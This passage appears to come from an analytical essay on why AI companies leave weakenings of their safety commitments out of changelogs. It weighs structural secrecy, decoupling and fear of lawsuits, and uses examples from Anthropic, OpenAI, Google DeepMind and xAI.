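People who rewrite a safety commitment know what they have added, but to find out what they have left out, they must check the old text clause by clause. The people who wrote those clauses may work in other departments or have left the company.

Zhu connects this problem with structural secrecy, a concept the sociologist Diane Vaughan used in her 1996 book on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In an organisation of specialists, each group sees only its own part of the work, so even when nobody is hiding information, nobody sees how far the whole has departed from the original standard.

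Structural secrecy predicts that changelogs for safety frameworks will be vague, because their writers describe each revision theme by theme, as the company understood it, and overlook the individual promises that changed. About a third of the material changes that Zhu compared with an account of the revision were partially announced in this way.

But structural secrecy doesn't explain why companies would be vaguer about bad news than good news. An author who has lost track of the old text should be about as likely to miss that a promise was strengthened as that it was weakened.

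### Describing the improvements

Zhu's other explanation comes from a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations often maintain rules and procedures that impress outsiders but do their daily work differently, which is known as decoupling. On this account, a company whose reputation depends on its safety framework would have reason to describe what it has added and say less about what it has loosened.

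Decoupling therefore predicts that companies will more often stay silent about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, Zhu found that companies did not announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu concludes that this difference fits decoupling but not structural secrecy.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than those percentages suggest. The gap disappears on the lenient reading, and much of it comes from one company. Across two revisions, Google DeepMind announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without DeepMind, the figures are 65% and 59%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Decoupling may describe DeepMind's announcements better than the industry's.

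The gap may also have an innocent explanation, which is that a new safety measure usually has a team that wants people to know about it, while nobody has the same reason to publicize a deleted sentence. Zhu accepts that changelog writers "may simply champion the new instruments". If so, companies should announce entirely new commitments most often, but they failed to announce 62% of them, a higher share than for strengthenings. This is only weak evidence against the innocent explanation, because over a third of these new commitments came from a single revision by Meta.

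Even a clear gap across the whole industry would not prove intent, as a study of medical research illustrates. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared the plans for 102 clinical trials with the articles that reported the results. Researchers had often left out measurements they had planned, and they were more likely to report a measurement in full if the result was statistically significant. When Chan's team asked the researchers about this, 42 of the 49 who replied denied leaving anything out, although the documents showed that they had. Some may have been lying, while others may have forgotten or never checked, so even asking them did not establish their motives.

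### Legal exposure

Fear of lawsuits could explain both why a company changes a commitment and why it doesn't announce the change. A precise promise gives a court or regulator a standard to judge the company by, so making it vaguer lowers the company's future risk, though not its liability for what it has already done. Announcing the change attracts attention, including from lawyers, but hiding it can lead to an accusation of deception.

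A company might weigh these risks with a simple calculation. Let A be the damage to the company from announcing a weakening, D the damage if outsiders discover an unannounced one, and q the probability that they do. The average damage from silence is q × D, which is less than A when q is less than A/D. D is usually larger than A because discovery brings the same news together with an accusation of concealment. If D is four times A, silence does less damage on average only when the chance of discovery is below 25%.

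The table compares what this reasoning predicts with what companies have done.

| Situation | Safer choice for the company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many people remember the promise | Announce the change | Anthropic explained why it was giving up its commitment to pause. |
| The promise is one clause in a long document | Say nothing | OpenAI left the new exemption for derived models out of its changelog. |
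| Nothing obliges the company to account for changes | Say nothing | xAI gave no account of its revisions in 2025. |
| The law requires a justification | Publish one | xAI appears to have published none for its June 2026 revision. |
| The company has promised a changelog | List every change | Anthropic's account of version 3.0 left out 27 material changes. |

The first three examples fit the prediction, but other explanations fit them equally well. The last two count against it. A company whose lawyers controlled its changelogs would be unlikely to leave gaps where the law or its own promise required an account of the changes. Fear of investors' lawsuits should also lead companies to publish either a complete account or none, since American securities law treats half-truths more harshly than pure silence. Most developers publish incomplete accounts, which are the riskiest option under that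 law.

The timing of the changes doesn't clearly support the theory either. California's SB 53 should have encouraged large developers to cut back their promises, but the share of changes that weakened commitments did not rise after the law took effect. This is a weak test, since some companies may have done so in advance.

There is little direct evidence that a company has acted on this incentive. Regulation influenced Microsoft's looser review schedule, but adopting a legal minimum is different from trying to avoid a lawsuit. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it called the policy a "voluntary framework" and described the targets in its new safety roadmap as "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". Both phrases would suit a company worried about lawsuits, since a goal is harder to sue over than a promise. But Karnofsky gave a different reason for the roadmap, saying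 that staff would work harder towards targets they could reach.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors it could face legal action over harm caused by its models. Any company preparing to sell shares would give such a warning, and it doesn't show that Anthropic has edited a commitment because of concern about lawsuits.

Neither Kaplan nor Karnofsky mentioned lawsuits in explaining why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, nor did OpenAI in explaining the end of its military ban. This is only weak evidence that lawsuits played no part. A company's conversations with its lawyers are usually confidential, even in court, so concern about lawsuits would leave less public evidence than any of the other motives.

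### How the risk of discovery affects the choice

The coverage of version 3.0 gives some idea of the criticism a company can face when it announces that it is weakening a commitment. Anthropic got little credit for its openness. Duffy and Eadicicco's headline accused the company of ditching its core safety promise, and Futurism suggested that it might be "heading down the same path of its rivals".

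But Anthropic did get to explain itself, because all three news reports, from CNN, Semafor and Futurism, quoted Kaplan's argument about competitors. By contrast, when The Intercept discovered that OpenAI had deleted its military ban, the headline said OpenAI had acted "quietly", and the company was left answering a reporter's questions. The headlines about Anthropic's missing White House commitments also used "quietly". Discovery seems to make the story worse, as the calculation assumes, though the comparison is rough because the promises differed in importance.

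Outsiders may also be unlikely to notice most edits. Reporters concentrated on the end of the pause commitment and paid little attention to the changes that Anthropic had not identified. Announcing one dramatic change may even make readers less likely to notice the smaller ones, since those who have found the news in a document have less reason to keep looking. If the chance that someone notices a change to a minor clause is only a few percent, silence does the company less harm on average than an announcement, even when discovery would do ten times as much harm.

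Outsiders can make unannounced changes less attractive to companies by monitoring more documents, which raises the chance of discovery, and by publishing what they find. A company that expects outsiders to notice every deletion has little to gain from omitting one from its changelog. It might respond by publishing a fuller changelog or by promising less, as it might under a legal duty to list changes.

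Critics also affect how much a company loses by announcing a change. Karnofsky wrote that he wants people to scrutinise revisions closely but judge them on their merits, without assuming that it is wrong to loosen a commitment. Anthropic benefits from that attitude, and a promise means little if breaking it has no consequences. But if critics treated an announced weakening as harshly as a hidden one, companies would lose less, on average, by staying silent whenever they had any chance of escaping notice.
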